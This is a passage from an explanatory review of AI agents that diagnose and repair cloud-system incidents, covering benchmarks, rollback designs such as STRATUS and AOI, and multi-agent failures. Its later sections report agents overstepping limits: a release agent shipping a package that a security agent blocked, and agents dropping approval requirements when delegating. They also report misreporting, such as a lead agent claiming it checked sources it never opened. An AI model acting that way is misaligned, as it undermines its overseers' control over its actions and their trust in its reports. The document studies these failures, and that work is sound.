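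An experienced engineer might find the standard too strict, since a log line saying that a database is read-only may be all the evidence one needs. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log line or event without checking the setting or resource behind it. In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent had guessed. In the remaining five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the benchmark hadn't listed. The objection has some merit for the 73, because such log lines often identify the fault, but Wang and colleagues reply that anyone about to make a repair needs to have seen the faulty setting itself.

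In other cases, the evidence was clearly insufficient. One agent saw a product catalogue's slowest responses rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004 and blamed an artificial delay in the code. Network trouble or an overloaded machine could also have caused the slowdown. The agent never opened the code, where it would have found an instruction to wait three seconds.

Agents can be made to check more. Wang and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 a larger allowance of queries and ran it in several kinds of software, including OpenAI's programming agent Codex. On TrainTicket, Codex raised the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% with a simple ReAct loop to 81%, and accuracy from 55% to 67%. It used about 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as ReAct. OpenCode, a similar program, used 2.8 times as many and did slightly worse than Codex on both measures.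 On OnlineBoutique, Codex raised the share with complete evidence from 68% to 83% and accuracy from 81% to 86%. The missing evidence therefore depends partly on when the software lets an investigation end, and a customer can improve that without waiting for a better model.

### How investigations go wrong

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate reasoning errors. They used ordinary software to turn the telemetry into alerts, then gave models the alerts and tools to explore a map of the system. They tested six open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, across 48,000 runs. On one dataset, the best model's first answer named both the right component and the right fault in at most 31% of cases. On cases drawn from OpenRCA, the figure was at most 3.5%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

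Letting the models explore step by step often didn't improve the diagnosis. They already had every alert, so they could learn little more about the incident by exploring. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that agents gain mainly from obtaining new evidence. Accuracy usually improved when Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts based on traces. These alerts were numerous and drew the models' attention to calls between services and away from other links, such as two programs sharing a machine.

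GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the runs for 16 types of reasoning failure and found an average of 4.6 to 5.1 types per run, depending on how the agent worked. The most common group was weakly supported claims, such as a causal link that no alert suggested, a cause placed after its effect, or an alert that didn't exist. Misreading a metric, or blaming the component that reported a symptom, was about equally common across models, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge of operations. Two of the researchers reviewed only 30 of GPT-5's assessments and found them reliable.

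Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis:

- settling on one explanation early,
- repeating steps without progress,
- choosing evidence arbitrarily,
- keeping a belief after evidence had contradicted it.

Each was associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points. They may not have caused the whole drop, because a difficult incident can make an agent both repeat itself and get the answer wrong.

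Lu and colleagues used stronger models and labelled failures by hand. Two of the researchers read all 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai (50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen) and gave the same labels to 144 of them. The percentages in the table are shares of these 154 failed runs, and one run can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence never gathered** | | |
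| No comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| No test of the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| No check of the resources or state of a named component | 34% | 64% |
| No check whether similar components showed the same signal | 2% | 25% |
| No closer look at a single program, endpoint or metric | 18% | 16% |
| No check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |
| **Evidence misread** | | |
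| Missing or flat data taken as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| The loudest anomaly taken as the cause | 42% | 33% |
| Telemetry misinterpreted, for example by confusing caller and callee | 86% | 62% |
| **Reasoning without support** | | |
| An early idea kept despite conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
| A cause outside the permitted list invented | 82% | 20% |
| A source abandoned after an error or empty result | 0% | 13% |

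Many of these errors treat a correlation as a cause. In the payment incident, an agent that follows the most prominent signal will blame checkout. One that confuses the two sides of a call may notice that payment is involved and still reverse cause and effect. Qwen more often made such mistakes because it failed to look for the relevant records, whereas Sonnet usually found them but misread them. The 82% figure for invented causes may reflect the answer format more than the diagnosis, and Lu and colleagues left that category out of their later comparison because the agents' formats differed too much.

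A long investigation is a sign that the diagnosis may be wrong, and an operator can see it while the agent is still working. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 51 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43 when it was right. With Sonnet, it averaged 38 and 31. Claude Code showed the same pattern.

Lu and colleagues turned their list into a set of checks called DiagGuard. Before the first query, the agent gets a profile of the available data and a list of steps that agents tend to skip. Before it reports, it must reconcile its answer with the evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark they tried. Twelve of the combinations used only 57 incidents, so the smallest gain amounts to two more correct answers. With the checks, agents skipped testing the links between services in significantly fewer runs (45%, down from 57%), but the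 checks didn't reduce misinterpreted telemetry.

When Wang and colleagues showed agents three successful investigations of incidents with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. A likely reason is that similar symptoms can have different causes, so an agent may copy an investigation of a different fault. Written procedures added one or two points, far less than in Pei and colleagues' test of Flow-of-Action with older models.

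The same agent can also give different diagnoses of the same incident. Lu and colleagues ran ThinkDepth.ai, with the model Doubao, five times on each of 400 incidents in another benchmark, AIOps 2025. Without DiagGuard, the agent was right 43.5% of the time on average, but it found the cause of 62.3% of the incidents at least once. It must therefore have been right in some runs and wrong in others on at least 23% of the incidents. Running an agent twice and comparing the answers would expose some errors, but not those it makes every time.

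### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

When researchers inject a fault, they know its cause, but the fault may be too simple to be a good test of diagnosis. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), which introduced the RCABench cases, criticises earlier public benchmarks for using such simple faults. To avoid this, 9,152 faults were injected under changing workloads, and only the 1,430 that noticeably affected users were kept. Eleven existing methods ranked the right cause first in only 21% of these cases on average. General-purpose agents later did far better on a sample of the same cases.

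The vendor Traversal raises other objections in *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*. It points out that the benchmark contains gigabytes of data while production systems generate petabytes a day, and that agents can scan files without waiting for queries. The benchmark also leaves out deployments and configuration changes, which often show which explanation is right in real incidents. An agent investigating the payment slowdown with this data would have no record of release 4.2. Traversal has a commercial interest in discounting a public test, but its point about missing changes is hard to dismiss. Cloud-OpsBench answers part of the criticism, since its agents query tools and can read configurations and source code, but none of its twelve tools provides a deployment history.

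*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* defends OpenRCA for a narrower purpose. OpenRCA was the only benchmark its authors found with labelled start times and a fixed vocabulary of fault reasons shared by two systems. Researchers can therefore write rules for one system and test them on the other. This makes OpenRCA useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't mean its scores predict how well an agent will do on call.

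Wang and colleagues took the fault types in Cloud-OpsBench from Kubernetes documentation, developer forums and earlier research, and rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. They accept that broader validation needs real incidents. Each case has one fault, and they kept a case only if the stored answers contained all the evidence needed to diagnose it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can diagnose combined causes, or whether it escalates when the evidence is inconclusive.

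The studies also share test systems. OnlineBoutique appears in Cloud-OpsBench, in the OpenRCA cases that Riddell and colleagues used, and in the test of Flow-of-Action. TrainTicket appears in Cloud-OpsBench and RCABench. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen these public applications in training, but argue that this affects both sides of a comparison equally. That is a fair defence of the rankings, but a figure such as 90% may still be too high for a company's private systems, which an agent won't know as well.

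*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real incidents. It uses reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub published after outages, with the passages that gave away the cause or the repair removed. Models have to infer both from what remains. But they get a written description and no telemetry to query, so an engineer has already done much of the work of deciding what matters. The benchmark also excludes reports without a stated cause or mitigation, which probably removes many of the incidents that nobody fully explained.

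A company can test an agent on real faults and real telemetry by replaying its own past incidents, as AWS suggests to its customers. The benchmarks show the value of recording whether the agent named the fault's mechanism as well as the service, which observation confirmed that mechanism, and whether a second run gives the same answer.

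## Can an agent change a live system without making it worse?

An agent can keep a bad repair from doing lasting harm if its measurements show the harm and it can undo the change. It can't undo deleting data or sending a message, and its measurements usually don't show a loss of spare capacity. In test environments, agents have undone their own failed repairs and then found better ones. There is almost no evidence from production services.

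### The steps of a safe change

Zhao and colleagues recommend the same sequence for any operational change. The agent checks that the preconditions hold, works out what else depends on the target, previews the change, and gets the approval required for that level of risk. It then applies the change to a small part of the system, checks the result, and rolls back if the check fails. In the payment incident, the change is a return from release 4.2 to 4.1.

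| Step | Rolling back release 4.2 | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition check | Release 4.1 is still available and can read the current database, and nobody else is changing the service | Something that changes a moment later |
| Dry run | The platform reports what it would change, without changing it | Whether payments would then go through |
| Limited first scope | One payment server out of 20 returns to 4.1 | Trouble that appears only once every server has changed |
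| Postcondition | 99% of calls finish in under 100 milliseconds, and the queues are back to normal | A fault that takes longer to return than the check lasts |
| Rollback of the change | If the check fails, the server gets release 4.2 again | Anything the server did in the meantime, such as charging a card |

The precondition check is very important here because if release 4.2 converted the database to a new format, release 4.1 may be unable to read it, and the rollback would break a service that had only been slow. A dry run wouldn't reveal that problem. In Kubernetes, a dry run processes a command and returns the result without saving it, which catches a malformed command but not a well-formed name for a release that doesn't exist.

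The small first step needs its own postcondition. After the agent repairs one of the 20 servers, about 95% of payment calls still go to faulty servers, so checkout stays slow even if the repair works. The agent should compare garbage collection on the repaired server with that on the other 19.

### When a successful command isn't a recovery

Kubernetes works from a description of the state its users want. A command to install release 4.1 changes that description and reports success before Kubernetes starts replacing the running programs. The replacements may then fail to start, or start but not work.

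*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last case. A microservice had been set up to run the wrong program. All its pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agent resumed work, found the wrong program and replaced it, and the next 120 requests all succeeded. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. A team that allows 1% of requests to fail would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident of meeting its target.

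The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the agent restarts the payment servers instead of rolling back the release, and the cache takes four hours to fill. A ten-minute check of response times would pass, and the slowdown would return that afternoon. Checking how fast memory grows would reveal the problem much sooner. Even after a correct rollback, the queues can take a while to drain, so an agent that checks too early may undo a repair that was working.

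### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

STRATUS repairs faults without waiting for a person. It has four agents, and an ordinary program decides which runs next. The *detection agent* determines whether something is wrong, and the *diagnosis agent* looks for the faulty component and the cause. Both have read-only access to the system. The *mitigation agent* plans a repair and carries it out, and the *undo agent* reverses the repair if it fails.

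To decide whether a repair has failed, the system needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

where |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of violated service-level agreements and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and a complete outage, written ⊥, has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent works in *transactions* of at most 20 commands. It records the state before the transaction, runs the commands, and keeps the result only if

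s_after ≠ ⊥ and μ(s_after) ≤ μ(s_before)

Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call this property *Transactional No-Regression*: between transactions, the severity is never higher than when the agent first detected the fault. This holds because the agent keeps only transactions that don't raise the severity, and undoing the others returns the system to its previous state.

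In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent shuts down a service, installs a bad version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests because it covers only what other agents see between transactions, while customers also experience the states during a transaction. In the second example, the service was off for a while and the incident became twice as severe before the undo. This could happen repeatedly. When Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on one benchmark, it retried at least once on more than 80% of the repair problems and at least five times on more than 30%.

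The proof also assumes that the system does not change while the agents are only reading. In the payment incident, the cache keeps filling, so severity can rise above b without any command from an agent. If severity rises during a correct rollback, STRATUS may undo the rollback. If traffic happens to fall during a harmful change, STRATUS may keep the change. Comparing changed servers with unchanged ones at the same moment would avoid many of these errors.

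A single severity score can also make a change that does more harm than good look like an improvement. If alerts and broken service-level agreements are weighted equally, a change that clears four alerts but breaks three more agreements lowers the severity by one, so the agent would keep it.

### Actions that can't be undone

Transactional No-Regression depends on three assumptions. They are fairly reasonable when the agent edits a setting, but each is less likely to hold when it deletes data or sends a message.

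STRATUS uses a lock so that only one of its agents can change the system at a time. This keeps agents from overwriting each other's work, but a single agent can still delete the table of orders or email every customer. The lock also doesn't cover other vendors' agents or customers. Orders that arrive during a transaction change the database, so restoring its exact earlier state would erase them.

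An undo has to restore the earlier state exactly. For each Kubernetes object it changes, STRATUS saves the previous version on a stack. To undo a transaction, it restores these versions, starting with the latest change. This suits configuration, because Kubernetes can return to a recorded description.

STRATUS either refuses a deletion command or replaces it with one it can reverse, such as moving the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive command. They also list interactions with outside systems as a limit, and sending an email is one example. A second email can correct a false outage notice, but customers may already have acted on the first.

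A restart is only partly reversible. The paper's illustration of the stack includes deleting a pod. Kubernetes can recreate the pod from its description, but the requests it was handling are lost.

Limiting a transaction to 20 commands limits how complicated it can get, but a single command can delete a database. Chen and colleagues chose the number based on success rates. With GPT-4o, success rose from 0% to about 54% as they raised the limit from 3 steps to 10, and agents gained little after 15. These results show how many steps a repair needs, not how much damage 20 steps can do. To limit the damage, a team would have to cap the number of servers, records or customers that a transaction may affect.

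For irreversible actions, the safeguard has to come before the command runs, either as a refusal or as a requirement for a person's approval. AWS's agent, for example, refuses to delete servers and databases even if an operator has approved the deletion.

### What the repair tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks. AIOpsLab runs demonstration applications, such as a hotel booking site and a social network, on a live Kubernetes cluster, injects a fault, and gives the agent tools for investigating and changing the system. Thirteen of its problems require a repair. ITBench also uses live environments and covers reliability, cost management and compliance. STRATUS attempted 18 of its repair problems. Each benchmark paper's first author also co-wrote the STRATUS paper, so this wasn't an outside test.

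| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 repairs | ITBench, 18 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own agent, GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| The same, without retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The same, with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| STRATUS, Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |

The best evidence for undo is in the AIOpsLab column. STRATUS solved two of the 13 problems on its first attempt. The total rose to three when it retried from the state the last attempt had left, and to nine when it restored the system before retrying. Failed repairs had apparently left the system harder to fix. The sample is tiny, though, and the 95% confidence interval for nine out of 13 runs from about 42% to 87%.

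On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the nine successes, the fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected pods, because the software that injected the fault didn't recognise the new ones. Chen and colleagues say that restarting pods may not work on persistent faults such as a wrong configuration. The payment release is a fault of this kind.

In the ITBench runs, about 44% of the commands that changed the system were errors that STRATUS easily noticed and corrected on the next attempt, such as switching a program to a version whose name the model had made up. Without an undo, side effects that set off no alert could have stayed in place, and the benchmark might not have detected them because it mostly checks for alerts.

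Retrying also takes time. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes and $0.88 per repair problem, compared with 3.7 minutes and $0.21 for the benchmark's own agent. The extra ten minutes might matter in an outage, though the extra cost hardly does.

A later benchmark, *SRE-Marathon* (2026), tests agents on a system that keeps running while faults overlap and alerts are noisy. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often found the fault, but as the load grew they rarely repaired it in time. Overlapping faults would probably weaken STRATUS's before-and-after comparison, since a new fault can raise the severity during a good repair.

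### Separating the planner from the commands

In STRATUS, the mitigation agent both plans the repair and runs the commands. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among separate agents. The *Observer* forms hypotheses and decides what to do next, but it can't run commands. A *Probe* runs read-only commands. An *Executor* can change the system, but only with commands that match one of 47 permitted patterns, and it can briefly inspect the target first. A fourth agent condenses the raw output, and the Observer sees only the condensed version.

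An agent on a production system would probably need both a list of permitted commands and an undo, because they protect against different mistakes. The list can rule out an email to customers, which no undo could reverse. But a permitted command can still be the wrong one. A pattern that allows the Executor to change the number of payment servers might also allow it to set the number to zero, unless somebody has set a minimum. When a command fails, the Executor analyses the error and writes a corrected command, but Yang and colleagues describe no undo like the one in STRATUS.

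AOI solved 53.8% of the 13 AIOpsLab repairs and STRATUS solved 23.1%, both using GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues credit the controls on AOI's Executor, which keep it from attempting a repair before the diagnosis is finished. That's plausible, but AOI also handles memory and long outputs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.9% with the benchmark's plain reference agent, which has neither design, so a stronger model raised the success rate more than AOI's controls did. But the success rate doesn't count the damage from failed attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that agents without an undo can leave a system worse than they found it, but don't report how often this happened. An agent that repairs 77% of faults but damages the system whenever it fails could easily be a worse choice than one that repairs 54% and does no damage.

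AOI's results also varied between runs. With a small open model, Qwen3-14B, it solved three of the 13 problems in each of five runs, but not the same three every time, since it solved six at least once. This weakens Yang and colleagues' interpretation of the constant rate as a sign of fixed limits in what AOI can do. A benchmark can reset the system and let the agent start again, which isn't possible in a live incident. Yang and colleagues plan to try AOI in production but haven't reported doing so.

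### Saving money on a healthy system

Agents can also change systems that are working, by adding or removing servers, tuning settings or cutting the cloud bill. Waiting does much less harm here than during an outage, so a team can make smaller changes and run longer checks. The danger is that the agent improves its metric by using up something nobody measures.

Suppose the payment service runs on 12 servers, each of which can handle 1,000 requests a second, and traffic peaks at 8,000. The service can lose four servers and still handle the peak. An agent told to cut costs removes three. The bill falls by a quarter and the service still meets all its targets, but now it can lose only one server. If two fail at the peak, the remaining seven can handle only 7,000 of the 8,000 requests a second, and retries begin to accumulate.

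STRATUS's rule wouldn't prevent this. There are no alerts, violations or unhealthy machines before the change or just after it, so the severity is zero both times and the agent keeps the change. The team has to state the reserve as a separate constraint on the number of servers n:

n ≥ ⌈peak traffic / capacity per server⌉ + f

Here f is the number of servers the service must be able to lose, and the brackets mean rounding up. With f = 2, the agent must leave no fewer than ten servers running. A person should choose f, because telemetry from a few quiet weeks gives little information about how many servers might fail together. Last month's peak may also be a poor guide to demand during a holiday sale. The team can test the reserve by switching off two servers in a planned experiment.

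Tuning has the same weakness. A cache with no size limit probably makes payments faster for the first few hours because it keeps more data in memory. An agent that compared settings by one hour of response times might well choose the configuration that caused the payment incident. Automatic scaling can make such a fault harder to see. Extra servers would absorb the retries for a while, but they would cost more and send more queries to the database.

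There is very little evidence on how well agents manage costs. ITBench includes cost management, but Zhao and colleagues describe its reported resolution rates as low and its coverage of scenarios as uneven. STRATUS's results on that benchmark are for repairs only. Zhao and colleagues' audit of published systems likewise found authority to make changes only in mitigation. For now, it seems sensible for a cost agent to recommend savings and leave the changes to engineers, as AWS's FinOps Agent does.

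### Evidence from production

The audit covers 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two, STRATUS and Nissist, can make changes. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and passing the rest to the on-call engineer. The evidence for Nissist is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which included no analysis of rollback.

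Zhao and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for a planned comparison in production that measures both recovery and adverse effects. Neither STRATUS nor Nissist has been evaluated this way. Twelve of the 22 systems have evidence from deployments or user studies, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Risky actions are hard to study because measuring an agent's mistakes in production requires letting it make mistakes on a live system.

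The audit left out products known only from marketing claims, and it selected representative papers without trying to count every system. AOI, for instance, isn't among the 22. The figure of two in 22 therefore can't be used to estimate how many companies let agents change their systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a wider review of research on cloud systems, reached a similar conclusion about the quality of the evidence, finding that support for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

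Narya, which Microsoft built before language-model agents existed, is the only system with the highest grade in Zhao and colleagues' review. It predicts failures that would affect virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, and takes a preventive action from a limited set. The evidence for it comes from fifteen months in production and includes nine experiments. Narya can't interpret an unfamiliar kind of log or work out why checkout is slow, but it chooses among few actions and measures the outcome automatically, so Microsoft could find out whether the actions helped.

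A general repair agent would take far longer to test this way. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 1,000 does harm, a team needs to see about 3,000 harmless changes in a row. A team that repairs ten incidents a month would need 25 years, and by then the agent and the service would have changed many times. A system that handles one common problem across thousands of machines could reach 3,000 changes much sooner.

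Zhao and colleagues therefore advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. They expect agents to gain many narrow permissions, and consider a single agent with permission to operate everything less likely. A narrow permission for the payment team might let an agent roll back any release that is less than a day old and hasn't changed the database, one server at a time.

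## What goes wrong when several agents act on the same systems?

Several agents can damage a system together even when each does its own job correctly. Two agents may have conflicting goals, or one may act on information that another has made out of date. Agents may also pass on a guess as a fact, or all make the same mistake. Most of the evidence comes from experiments outside IT operations, but AWS has published a detailed account of a large outage in which two ordinary automated processes interfered with each other.

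### Conflicting goals

Suppose the payment service receives 8,000 requests a second and each server can handle 1,000. A reliability agent adds two servers whenever the average load is above 70%. A cost agent from another vendor removes two whenever the load is below 75%. With 10 servers the load is 80%, so the reliability agent adds two. The load falls to 67%, so the cost agent removes them, and the cycle repeats. Even 11 servers wouldn't end the cycle, because the load would be 73%, which triggers both agents.

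If each agent acts every half hour, the service gains and loses two servers 48 times a day. New servers start with empty caches, and a server that shuts down may drop the requests it was handling. Yet each agent's log records only successes, because the load fell whenever the reliability agent acted and the bill fell whenever the cost agent did. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, so testing each component can't replace testing the whole system.

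The customer could end this cycle by leaving a range in which neither agent acts. If the reliability agent added servers only above 80% and the cost agent removed them only below 60%, both would leave 12 servers alone. Both vendors would have to let customers set these thresholds. This is also harder when an agent's goal is a sentence such as "cut costs without hurting performance", because the agent may judge the same load differently from one day to the next.

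Letting the agents talk to each other may not resolve the conflict. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents using recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked for different people or organisations. In some software-release tests, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. The objection was just a message, and would be binding only if the deployment system refused any release that the security agent hadn't cleared.

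### Outdated information and the AWS outage of October 2025

An agent reads the state of a system, decides what to do and then makes a change. If something else changes the system in between, the decision may no longer be right. Ordinary software has the same problem, which engineers call a race condition.

A race condition in software that used no language model disabled DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in AWS's Northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the work continues if one copy fails.

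The failure took six steps. The plan numbers and the names A and B are added here for illustration.

1. Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force, and began applying it to DynamoDB's addresses one by one.
2. A ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applied plan 140 to every address quickly, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
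4. A reached the main regional address and replaced plan 140 with plan 100. Its check from step 1 was now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was so old. This removed every network address for the regional service.
6. With the active plan gone, the records were inconsistent, and no Enactor could apply a later plan. Engineers had to repair them by hand.

AWS already made each update a transaction, which kept two Enactors writing at the same time from leaving a mixture of two plans at one address. But this didn't stop A from writing a complete but outdated plan. If A had compared plan numbers as part of each write, the write in step 4 would have failed.

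Engineers identified the DNS records as the source after 50 minutes and restored them after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but problems in other services continued until the next afternoon. One of these problems also came from outdated information. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the check, left service, passed the next check and returned. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity away. Engineers eventually switched off the failover so that healthy equipment could return to service.

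### What do language models add to this old problem?

Agents usually take longer than ordinary automation to decide, which gives other changes more time to intervene. If other agents and people change a service at random times, λ times an hour on average, the chance of at least one change during a delay of t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If a system changes six times an hour, the chance of a change between reading and writing is under 2% for a script that takes ten seconds and 63% for an agent that takes ten minutes. Many of those changes won't matter, but the agent can't know that without checking again. Its earlier readings stay unchanged in the model's input, with no sign that they are out of date unless the software adds one.

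An agent's actions are also harder to test in advance, because its steps can vary from run to run and engineers can't list every order in which two agents might act. The Enactors, by contrast, had one narrow job, so AWS could reconstruct the race and change the code to prevent it.

Agents could help with failures like the one at AWS, though. AWS's automation couldn't repair the empty record, whereas an agent might recognise that a major service shouldn't have zero addresses and restore the last working plan. But the agent would then be a fourth program writing to records that three Enactors already change, so it would need the same check on each write.

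### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose the monitoring agent reports a 60% probability that release 4.2 caused the payment slowdown and adds that it couldn't rule out the database. The cloud agent shortens this to "likely cause: release 4.2". The ticketing agent writes "Cause: release 4.2", and a deployment agent reads the ticket and starts a rollback. No agent has invented anything, but an engineer who reads only the ticket wouldn't know that the cause is uncertain. If the original estimate was sound, the rollback has a 40% chance of missing the real cause.

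If each of four handoffs is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

For a chain of four handoffs to be right 95% of the time, each handoff would have to be right about 98.7% of the time. If each is right only 95% of the time, the result doesn't depend much on whether the errors are independent. The chain is right 80% of the time if errors never coincide, and up to 95% of the time if the same requests cause trouble at every handoff. Catching errors helps much more. If each receiving agent detected and corrected four out of five errors, a handoff would go wrong only 1% of the time and the chain would be right about 96% of the time.

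Agents seem to do very little of this checking by themselves. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the pages. Some agents repeated calculations, and checks happened where the software required them. Agents also dropped, narrowed or broadened a job's conditions, such as price ceilings and approval requirements, when delegating it. In the payment incident, "roll back one server, then check" might become "roll back the payment service".

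The tests covered fields such as law, customer service and security. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labelling and claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. Still, they found no re-checking across many runs, which is a good reason not to assume the next agent in a chain will catch a mistake.

In an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and measured how often each type of failure occurred. The seven systems they examined failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. People defined 14 types of failure from about 150 of the records, and a language model then labelled the full set. The shares below are of all the failures the model labelled.

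| Kind of failure | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting away from the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking of the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

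Many of these failures could happen to a single agent. Only about a tenth are of the types closest to a bad handoff: assuming instead of asking, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. The high failure rates therefore don't measure the harm of using several agents. The models are also old, mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families.

A handoff can fail because of one missing detail. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and its logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues point out that such errors occurred even when agents within a single framework communicated in ordinary language, so a standard message format such as A2A's wouldn't have prevented them. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise found that replacing A2A with a direct connection made no systematic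 difference to the results.

Improving the content of the messages might help more. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an investigation's record separate observed facts from inferences and state how uncertain the inferences are. A ticket could then include the label "inferred, 60%, database not ruled out", and the deployment system could wait to act on an inference until someone had tested it.

Without such a rule, a failed chain may look successful. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, reports that faulty runs often finish without a clear error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability even though its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

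### When agents agree on the wrong answer

Asking several agents and taking the majority answer seems a natural way to catch mistakes. Suppose each of three agents has a 70% chance of diagnosing a fault correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority answer is also right 70% of the time, and an engineer learns no more from their agreement than from one agent's answer. If they instead make errors independently when choosing between two answers, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time.

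Voting among agents can make difficult diagnoses less accurate. The best model in Cloud-OpsBench solved 29% of the hard slowdowns on TrainTicket. If three independent agents each had that accuracy and the wrong ones all chose the same cause, the majority would be right only 20% of the time.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options. Two models choosing among those options at random would agree a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority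 vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

A customer who buys agents from three vendors may get the same answer from all three, because the products might run on the same model. A2A doesn't require vendors to disclose which model they use.

#### mABC's vote

mABC, the panel of agents that votes on the cause of a fault, is a useful test because it was built for IT operations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MABC* (a different team from the one behind the Sock Shop agents), gave its seven agents separate roles, such as collecting data, tracing dependencies and estimating each component's probability of failure. When one agent gives an answer, any other can call a vote on it. Each vote has the weight

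w = w_c × w_e

where w_c rises with participation and w_e with "expertise". Both have a maximum of 1.5. Voting adds 0.1 to w_c, which also loses up to 3% after each vote, so an agent that starts at 1 and keeps voting reaches the maximum in five to eight rounds. An agent gains 0.01 in w_e when its vote matches the final outcome and loses 0.01 when it doesn't.

A proposal passes if enough of the total voting weight supports it and enough takes part in the vote, for example half in each case. With both thresholds at half, the participation requirement adds nothing, because everyone who supports a proposal has also taken part. The paper also contradicts itself about what passing means. In one passage it means the answer is approved, but in another it means the agent has to answer again.

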